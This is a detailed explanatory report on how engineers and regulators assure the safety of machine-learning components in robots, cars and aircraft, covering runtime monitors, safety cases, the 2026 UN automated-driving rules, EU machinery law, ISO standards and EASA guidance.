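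A more ambitious monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, compares each image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image is too unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains which gaps such a monitor might reveal, using the example of a network that detects European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the network's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may include too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that does appear in the training data.

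The last case is the hardest for a monitor that looks only for unusual images, because the image looks ordinary. Suppose half the detector's dangerous failures occur in scenes that resemble the training data, and a monitor catches 90% of the others. The robot would still have 55% of its original dangerous failures, so a rate of one in 10,000 encounters would fall only to about one in 18,000.

False alarms also limit how useful a monitor can be. At ten images a second, the robot processes 36,000 images an hour. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images would raise 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The engineers could require several rejections in a row before stopping the robot, but this delays the response to a real problem. It also may not prevent false alarms, because they may persist from one image to the next just as misses do.

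A monitor's errors can also be dangerous. In the simulated braking system SMIRK, the anomaly detector made the system about eighteen times as likely to miss nearby pedestrians, because the car does not brake when the detector rejects an image. If the warehouse robot stopped whenever its monitor rejected an image, the same error would only delay it.

Monitors that check definite rules have an easier task. In the space-debris project with the robot arm, Farrell and colleagues report that runtime monitors could detect deliberately introduced faults. A rule about consistency over time could also help the warehouse robot. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a perception system should predict what it will detect next and treat a large error as a warning. If the detector finds a picker four metres away and then reports nobody at three metres, the robot should assume the picker is still there. This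 would catch some persistent misses, but not those where the detector never found the picker.

### When stopping is safe, and what it costs

An override works only if the robot has a safe action to take. The warehouse robot can safely stop, because a stationary robot on a flat floor is unlikely to hurt anyone. The main drawback is lost work, because the scanner also stops the robot for cartons. Driving more slowly makes these stops less frequent. At 1 metre per second the robot brakes in 25 centimetres and travels another 25 while the scanner reacts, so the protected distance can shrink from 1.5 metres to half a metre. The robot can then pass closer to obstacles without stopping, but each trip takes twice as long.

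A car at speed has no equally simple option. A car that barely meets the American braking standard needs 70 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and travels another 7 metres during a quarter-second reaction. A scanner that braked for any object less than 77 metres ahead would stop the car at many bends, because signs and parked vehicles would lie straight in front of it. To avoid this, the monitor would have to identify which objects are in the car's path and which matter, and would probably need machine learning to do so. Stopping can also endanger the traffic behind or block an ambulance.

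Bloomfield and Rushby describe a choice for cars between monitors that engineers can assure but that intervene crudely, and monitors that behave acceptably but that nobody can assure. They cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. But a car has only a few emergency responses, mainly braking and swerving, so a set of simple monitors might be enough even though accidents have many causes. They suggest a different monitor for each type of driving, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. Engineers would also have to assure the part that decides which monitor to use.

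Adding a layer between the main system and the emergency system can make crude interventions rarer. Nuclear power stations have an operating control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits while it runs, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to the highest standard. The second system reduces the number of expensive shutdowns. In a car, the main software might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency system would treat it as an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer could change lanes earlier. Even if engineers can't strongly assure the middle layer, the emergency system remains as a backup.

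For some machines, reaching a safe state is a complicated task. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work. A drone that loses its signal cannot just switch off its motors, so it has to retrace its path and land without hitting the walls, the equipment or a person. A surgical tool that stops halfway through a cut may leave the patient bleeding, and withdrawing it automatically may cause further injury. A simple controller can still limit the tool's force, speed and range of movement, but it cannot determine whether the tissue within those limits is what the surgeon meant to cut.

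## What does a safety case add, and who can judge it?

A robot maker with test results, data audits and an independent safeguard still has to explain why together they justify calling the robot safe. A safety case puts that explanation in writing, so that someone else can check the reasoning as well as the evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety documents first had to include an argument linking the design and tests to the conclusion that the system was safe. In the 1990s engineers began to divide the argument into explicit claims.

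*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object, such as "the scanner detects a person lying on the floor". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support.

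### A small case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot has both the person detector and the laser scanner. The top claim is that, in the warehouse described, it fails dangerously in at most 5 of every 100 million encounters with people. The argument is that a dangerous failure can happen only if both sensors miss the same person or the braking system fails. The top claim therefore depends on four smaller claims.

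| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner misses a person in at most 1 encounter in 100,000 | 300,000 encounters without a miss |
| The detector reacts too late in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters without a late reaction |
| At most 0.4% of the scanner's misses share a cause with a failure of the detector | 750 staged encounters in which the scanner cannot see the person and the detector reacts in time |
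| The brakes and safety controller fail in at most 9 encounters in a billion | Conventional design analysis and component tests |

If all four are true, then in every 100 million encounters shared causes account for 4 failures, coincidence for 0.1 and the braking system for 0.9. The total is 5, which is the target's limit.

This argument greatly reduces the testing required. The longest test in the table takes 15,000 robot-hours, or about two months for a fleet of fifty, whereas testing the whole robot directly would take thirty years. Nearly all of this reduction depends on the claim about shared causes, but the 750 staged encounters cover only the causes the engineers thought of.

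Confidence in the whole case is also lower than confidence in any one of its tests. Each of the three statistical tests supports its claim with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in a top claim by multiplying the confidence in the claims below it, if those are independent. Even if the braking claim is certain, the result is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%. To reach 95% overall, the engineers would need about 98.3% for each test, which takes 36% more encounters.

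### Reasons to doubt it

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report from a pilot site that neither sensor detected a picker lying beside a pallet. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the testers may have used the robot's own camera recordings to decide whether anyone was present, so a person hidden from the camera was never counted as a miss. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. If the 30,000 encounters all involved the same forty workers, for example, they provide less information than 30,000 independent ones.

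The top argument also has a gap, because none of the four claims covers a person standing behind the robot. The camera and scanner both face forward, but the robot may have to reverse out from under a shelf. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the engineers add a "side claim", supported by its own evidence, that their list of possible failures is complete. Someone trying to support that claim would have a good chance of noticing that the robot reverses.

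According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers using Bloomfield and Rushby's method can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the robot or the case to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. A second scanner at the back would address the doubt about reversing, and tests at other sites would address the doubt about the forty workers. If a significant doubt remains and nobody can reduce it, the case has failed.

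### Keeping the case from becoming one-sided

The people who write a safety case usually want the robot to go into use, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. Bloomfield and Rushby designed their method, Assurance 2.0, to counter this bias at every step.

One of its rules is that evidence must distinguish a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of this:

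(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the engineers cite 99.9% recall on unrelated photographs as evidence for the detector's claim. Whether the detector reacts in time depends mainly on how long its misses persist, which the photographs do not show. If the probability of such a score is 60% when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, the measure is only 0.09. A clean run of 30,000 encounters is much stronger evidence. A detector that does not meet the claim has at most a 5% chance of producing one, while a detector twenty times better than required has an 86% chance, so the measure is 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby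 do not generally recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough.

Asking the same question can expose careless wording. In their example, an analyst claims that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count, so the analyst has to claim that it passed N tests in a row and failed no others.

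In Assurance 2.0, the case also includes a search for defeaters and a record of how each one was handled. A company can go further and have a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the robot is unsafe. The second team has the easier job, because it needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a wholly independent team may produce objections that have little to do with the original case.

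UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for the product and prescribes no particular technology. Most of it lists hazards, situations and common bad arguments that the maker must consider. The maker can leave some of these out, but has to explain why. The list draws on other people's experience, so a team that forgot about reversing might find it there. UL 4600 also calls for an assessor who is independent of the developers, though not necessarily from an outside certification company. The standard is mainly about what a case should cover, so it can be used alongside Assurance 2.0, which is mainly about how to reason.

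Neither gives a reliable measure of how good a finished case is. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments, which found that all of them could produce implausible results. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of defeaters resolved out of the number identified, but nobody has defined how much confidence each one adds. A case could score nine out of ten when the unresolved defeater is the picker whom neither sensor noticed. The maker could also raise the score by adding ninety trivial defeaters and resolving them all.

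Researchers at the University of Warwick and the driving company Wayve have applied Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end driving system, where nobody can make separate claims about a detector. Their paper, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), instead divides the case by phase of the work, from requirements through testing to use after release. Within each phase, they look for problems under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Under measurement, for example, someone might ask how the testers knew that a person was present. The paper still lists confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

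### The UN rules for automated driving

Safety cases are about to matter much more for cars. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operating domain, including those that may ask a human to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

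The safety management system is how the company organises itself to keep its vehicles safe, from development to use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the system must undergo periodic independent audits, internal and external. If the warehouse robot came under such a rule, an auditor might ask who can approve a retrained detector, then check in the records whether that person approved the last five.

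The safety case must show, through claims, arguments and evidence, that the vehicle's driving system presents no unreasonable risk. The rules' requirements for how the car drives are qualitative. For example, it must respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task and try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the type-approval authority reviews the case under Regulation No. 185. Under the GTR, the reviewer may be a designated assessor, depending on the country.

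The maker's evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover many variations of a situation, testers can stage emergencies with mannequins on a track, and real roads expose the vehicle to events nobody planned. The maker must show that its simulators are credible, and the authority audits the scenarios the maker chose to see whether they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

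The authority can also demand demonstrations or further tests. It cannot repeat the maker's whole programme, but a few tests can expose a false claim. Suppose the maker claims that its car fails in at most 1% of runs in some scenario, and the authority sees two failures in 20 runs. If the claim were true, a result that bad would have a probability of at most 1.7%, so the authority has good reason to reopen the case. So few runs could never establish that the claim is true, though, because even 20 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

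After approval, the maker has to monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events. The rules also assume that the software does not keep learning in the vehicle.

Ordinary tests still apply to the rest of the car alongside the safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that, at the same session, the forum amended about 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to vehicles without a driver's controls. One earlier draft would have let makers use the safety case to show that an automated vehicle is stable under braking and steering. In January 2026, the working group approved a proposal to remove that option, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving also supplements performance tests with the maker's documentation because these systems are complex, according to its preamble on EUR-Lex.

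### Legal force and the American position

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty among countries that mostly use type approval, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and each accepts approvals granted by the others. It is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The UN News report's estimate of "roughly one month" from adoption is therefore too short for No. 185. A country can accept the regulation but postpone applying it.

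GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It serves as a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. According to UNECE's record of the January 2026 session, China is basing a national regulation on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

The United States helped to write the GTR and supported its adoption. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January, invited views on whether the draft was feasible, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it would affect innovation. It also explains that parties to the 1998 treaty are expected to start a national process for adopting the text, and must notify the forum in writing if they conclude that they cannot adopt it. Sidley says the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt the text as regulation.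 American standards have to be objective, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a manufacturer would be judging its own safety case.

NHTSA is using voluntary guidance instead, alongside its work on a binding competency test. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* describes the agency's plan to replace its 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, taking public comment on each draft before combining them. NHTSA opened the process on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for at least a year. A GlobalAutoRegs summary of the agency's October presentation to the UN group lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, safety management systems, work zones and emergency responders. American companies may therefore receive official advice on how to write a safety case without having to submit one, though those that also sell in Europe or Japan will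 have to write one.

### The Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's recently completed safety case should have identified.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". An independent adviser was also involved but did not prevent these failures. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash as an example of the confirmation bias that can result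 when people focus only on proving a claim.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents, argues more broadly that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will collect support for that conclusion. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis does, and use what they find to change the design.

Assurance 2.0 accepts much of this criticism, and a countercase is close to what Leveson wants. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes "personal bias has affected the case" among its standard defeaters. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Another point in favour of safety cases is that the Nimrod's open hazards were written down, so a competent reader could have found them before the crash.

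But there is little evidence that the newer methods work better in practice. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and in research projects, but had not yet evaluated whether countercases are useful. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers for *Defeater Cards* (2026) and found that engineers still record defeaters inconsistently, often without saying who raised an objection or why someone dismissed it. They warn that this makes it possible to game an audit, and propose a standard form for each defeater. For a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, the form might record the objection that turbulence is stronger higher up, the heights at which this matters and the risk that remains after any fix. They have tried the form on two systems but have not yet studied how well other people use it.

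### What counts as safe enough

A safety case for the warehouse robot starts from a number, while a case under the UN rules starts from the phrases "unreasonable risk" and "competent and careful" human driver. Participants in public workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport often found the second phrase somewhat ambiguous. Makers may interpret it differently, so an authority may have to compare a case based on crash statistics with one based on a list of good driving habits.

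The working group has not even settled whom the car must protect. In May 2026 it considered a proposal to include animals among "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs' account of the drafting, some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

Supporters of safety cases reply that a single number would leave out too much. Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, and Widen, a law professor, propose several criteria that a vehicle should meet together. It should be no riskier than a human driver in comparable conditions, shift no risk onto vulnerable groups and avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person. It should also conform to industry standards, meet detailed regulatory requirements and address ethics and equity. These criteria are more specific than "reasonable", and a car with good average figures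 could fail some of them. A maker would still need thresholds for several.

Authorities could also make the standard clearer as they gain experience. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods that an authority has already accepted as sufficient. A maker can use one of these or show that its own method is equivalent, and if the authority agrees, it can add the new method to the accepted ones. This approach will not help the first applicants much, and they may also have to apply without the UN's main guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect.

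### Fewer experts than the makers

An authority needs people who can tell a good argument about a neural network from a bad one, and most such people work for the companies. It also has a lot of material to review. The safety case for SMIRK, a simulated braking system, needed 34 documents and other items, though it covered only one clear rural road with one pedestrian.

A small team can still learn something by sampling. Suppose a safety case rests on 1,000 documents, and 20 of them contain serious errors. Reviewers who read 100 chosen at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20, which would justify a closer look at the rest. If only one document contains a serious error, their chance of finding it is 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single fatal mistake by an otherwise careful company.

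Mutual recognition makes every country depend on the competence of the authority that grants the approval. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for an authority's expertise also applied to authorities that only accept approvals granted elsewhere. The United Kingdom answered that they applied only to the granting authority. This spares small countries from assessing every car, but a maker can take its safety case to the authority it expects to be easiest to satisfy. On the related question of when simulation can replace physical tests, GlobalAutoRegs lists the qualifications of authorities and testing bodies among the unsettled issues.

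Outside reviewers could help. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American consumer group Center for Auto Safety, includes a question on whether the company has passed a safety-case audit by competent, qualified and independent auditors. The same problem then applies to the auditors, who may depend on the company for their fees. The UN's remedy is a workshop where authorities compare how they apply the rules. It first met on 15 October 2026 and can continue until November 2028.

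### Secrecy

Safety cases contain designs, test results and known weaknesses, so companies rarely publish them in full. This prevents pedestrians who share the road with a company's cars, and researchers who might spot a defeater, from checking the argument. Waymo published a description of its method in 2023, which lets outsiders criticise the approach but not the evidence. Companies reply that the authority sees the confidential material, and that publishing a list of weaknesses could help competitors or attackers. But publishing a case also lets outsiders find problems in it, as with SMIRK, where readers could notice that the researchers had loosened one of the system's limits.

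Lee and colleagues propose a compromise, a registry in which authorities store verified cases and share them with oversight bodies. An authority could then compare a new argument about kneeling pedestrians with earlier ones from other companies, though the public would still see very little.

The authority itself may not see all the evidence. Many carmakers will buy their driving system from a supplier, and in October 2026 the United Kingdom and its approval authority, the VCA, presented a paper on whether to approve such systems separately from the car. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists two advantages, independent audits and less repeated assessment when several car models use the same system. The disadvantages include uncertainty about who is legally responsible and the possibility that companies will withhold information. A carmaker that doesn't know how the supplier tested the detector cannot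 properly defend a claim that depends on it. The paper suggests shared requirements for management systems and a final validation in the actual vehicle.

### Requirements that nobody has to check

In a paper for the same October meeting in Sydney, the United Kingdom compared the two sections of Regulation No. 185 that set requirements with a later section on how to assess compliance. It found requirements with no specific assessment, assessments with no corresponding requirement, and cases where the two did not match directly.

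When a requirement has no matching assessment, each authority decides for itself what evidence to ask for. If a rule required the warehouse robot to warn people before it moved, one inspector might want a demonstration in a noisy aisle, while another might accept a sentence in the safety case. Under mutual recognition, both approvals would be equally valid. An assessment with no matching requirement is unfair to makers, who could have trouble over something the rules never told them to do. The paper lists five options for the assessment section: keep it, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it. Removing it would end the inconsistencies but leave inexperienced authorities with even less guidance.

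Some of the guidance on management systems may also be getting weaker. One proposal from July 2026 would replace the expectation that a company actively develops its staff's competence through structured training with a check that training plans exist. Another would change "effective communication channels" to "communication channels". An auditor can check that a plan exists much more easily than that it works, but the Nimrod was unsafe even though it had a safety case.

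Under the Dutch proposal for an "AI management system", presented later in October, the authority would rely on audits of this kind for the learned components themselves and would not need AI tests designed for each product. The audited system would run alongside a company's existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and would follow standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management.

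This suits companies that retrain their networks every few weeks, since no authority could review a full safety case that often. It also avoids technical rules that the next kind of network would make obsolete. But its value depends on how much assessors can learn about each new version from auditing the process. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues showed that the amount of retesting depends heavily on how sure assessors are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Nobody has measured how much confidence a good audit would justify.

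A fixed test of the product would catch some faults that an audit would miss. If retraining made the warehouse robot's detector worse at recognising people lying on the floor, repeating the 750 staged encounters would probably reveal it. An auditor could confirm that the company had repeated those encounters as its procedure required, but only if the procedure included them.

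## What is asked of learned components in factory, flying and medical robots?

The UN's car rules let a learned component do all of the driving if the maker can argue convincingly that the result is safe. Those rules do not cover warehouse robots, aircraft or surgical machines, whose regulators mostly limit what a learned component may do according to how much harm its failure could cause.

### Factory robots and their certified parts

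ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working installation with tools, conveyors and fences. Wheeled robots that carry shelves fall under a separate standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, which takes a similar approach.

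ISO 10218 sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as the emergency stop, the speed limit and stopping when someone enters the work area. Many of these functions must reach performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Makers normally meet this level with conventional certified parts, such as a laser scanner and a safety controller. A learned component can then choose which object to pick up and how to grip it, because the certified parts will stop the arm if it moves too fast or too close to a person. A maker who wanted the learned component itself to stop the arm would have to show that it reaches level d, using methods designed for conventional hardware and software.

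A technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by how directly they can affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | The person detector alone decides when to brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the scanner for signs of wear |
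| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety system | An AI assistant drafts the braking code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The detector slows the robot early, and the scanner makes the emergency stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A network counts boxes on the shelves |

TR 5469 also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but additional methods can make up the difference. For class III, nobody has identified sufficient methods. The person detector belongs in class II or III.

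Level C can hide how much a robot depends on its learned component. Suppose the scanner misses a person in one encounter out of 100,000, and the robot has 20 encounters an hour. If the scanner had to handle all of them, the robot would fail dangerously about once in 5,000 hours. To meet the target of one failure per million hours, the learned detector, which is officially outside the safety function, must slow the robot in time in 99.5% of encounters, leaving the scanner to act in the other 0.5%. This also assumes that the detector and scanner fail independently.

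TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. According to the National Academies, a planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements and validation methods for AI in safety functions and to be a foundation for standards in many sectors, including IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

### Europe's machinery rules

From 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation will apply to factory and warehouse robots sold in the European Union. Makers can self-certify most machines, but a third party must assess six higher-risk categories, according to the European Parliament's summary. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two, which IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes in full, concern machine learning that ensures safety functions and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components sold separately, and the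 other covers systems built into a machine. If the warehouse robot's maker trained its own detector and the rule applied, the outside assessor would examine only the detector.

The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a category belongs on the compulsory list if it carries a serious risk and meets at least one of four conditions. Two of these fit learned components well: no recognised standards cover the relevant requirements, or the methods for assessing the risk are uncertain. The law responds to that uncertainty by requiring an independent assessor, who has no better methods than the manufacturer.

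Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. A narrow reading covers only components that keep learning after sale, so a robot with a detector frozen before sale would not need an outside assessment. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the term as including pre-trained networks, even frozen ones, because they evolved during training. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it gains from the broad reading. But the narrow reading would leave the two categories almost empty, since few makers would let a safety component keep learning in a customer's factory.

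The choice of reading matters less for a detector sold separately as a safety component. A second list in the regulation includes devices that detect people. Makers of products on that list can assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards the Commission has recognised as a way to meet the law. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a draft record of an April meeting, notes concerns that existing standards only partly cover the AI requirements. Until better standards exist, such a detector would probably need assessment by a notified body on either reading. But a frozen detector built into a robot could fall outside both lists.

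An official guide, which will not be legally binding, is supposed to help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. In October the editors had still not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Four manufacturers' associations had earlier asked that the AI provisions not apply until at least two years after the official work on interpretation ended. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected, and IBF Solutions reports that the associations dropped the request in 2026 without giving a reason.

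The regulation also sets requirements for self-evolving control systems themselves. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data about its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

### What the 2026 changes to the AI Act did

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was due to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, on subjects such as data governance and human oversight. A July 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removes machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

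Ståhl and Romani (2026), two ETUC officials, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They say the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the Act.

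Their complaint about delay is weaker than it looks, because the same law also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's record-keeping requirement could also cover the forklift, if "self-evolving" includes its network. Their complaint about content is stronger. The Commission must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the Act, but until it publishes a text, neither workers nor makers can tell what that will mean for a braking system.

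The unsettled phrase may also matter under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a product as a high-risk safety component only if the product needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen detector needs no such assessment, it might also fall outside the new AI requirements.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. If the warehouse robot meets its target only when its detector works 99.5% of the time, a failure of the detector endangers people, even if the maker argues that the detector only reduces abrupt stops and that the scanner provides the safety.

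### Robots that have to balance

Cutting the power is a good emergency response for most factory robots, but a two-legged robot would fall over. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall, with its mass spread evenly from head to foot, would topple with its head reaching the floor at a speed of:

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

That is more than three times the warehouse robot's driving speed. ISO has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

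To stop safely, a legged robot has to keep its balance while it kneels or sits down, so its balance controller is part of the safety function. Developers often train these controllers by reinforcement learning. The National Academies note that this method can produce highly effective controllers, but relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes. If the balance controller is learned, the maker cannot use the usual factory solution of keeping learned components outside the safety function. The maker could instead use a conventional balance controller or put the robot's upper body on a wide wheeled base. It could also keep people further away than the robot's height plus the distance it might stumble, but then the robot could not work beside them.

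Companies also want to sell humanoids as general-purpose machines, which makes the operating domain hard to define. A robot arm is general-purpose too when it leaves its maker, but the integrator then sets its task, tools and surroundings, and assesses the finished installation. This works because the arm stays bolted in place. A humanoid, however, can walk into another room, and its owner can give it a new task by speaking to it.

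The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of situations a robot must handle. The warehouse robot's engineers needed 300 encounters for each of nine combinations of posture and lighting, or 2,700 in total. If a humanoid can do 100 tasks with 50 kinds of object, and both the task and the object may affect how it should behave around people, the nine combinations become 45,000. At 300 encounters each, its engineers would need 13.5 million.

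A maker could have the robot refuse work outside a stated domain. However, the National Academies point out that the component that checks whether a machine is inside its domain may itself use machine learning and make mistakes. In an open world, the robot will also meet unfamiliar objects inside its domain. They give an example of a learned robot that grasps objects far less successfully when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. A maker may therefore find it easiest to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirement to stay within a "defined task and movement space" by selling the humanoid for a few tasks in one kind of building.

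### Learning assurance for aircraft

According to the National Academies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally works with a developer early in the design of a safety system, while NHTSA more often becomes involved near the end.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an approach to learned components called "learning assurance", which adds steps for data and training to the usual development process. The steps resemble those of AMLAS, but an aviation authority decides whether the evidence is good enough. Developers also have to show that the model maintains its performance on new inputs from the operating domain and under disturbances.

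In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by the role left to people. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, and at level 2 it can decide or act automatically under human oversight. At level 3 it works with little or no real-time human intervention. The "No Entry" sign detector described earlier would be at level 1 if it only warned the pilots, and at level 2 if it also applied the brakes under their supervision.

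EASA published its first proposed AI specifications in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, but not level 3. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. A concept paper from June 2026 extends EASA's thinking to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, but it only proposes guidance.

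Developers are presenting correspondingly modest uses. The ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September included a system that helps crews compare options during a flight. Its maker promises that the pilot "remains the decision-maker". EASA cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the pilots' association ECA wants the workings of AI systems to be open to scrutiny and considers "black box" systems unsuitable.

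### A cap on what the network may do

The detailed method for aircraft makers is supposed to come from a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up the committee in 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

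The first edition covers only supervised learning and models that do not change in use. It also limits how much harm a failure may cause. Aviation engineers assign software a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft allows learned components in aircraft only at level C or below, where the worst failure is "major", which is less severe than hazardous. A major failure might greatly increase the crew's workload or cause minor injuries.

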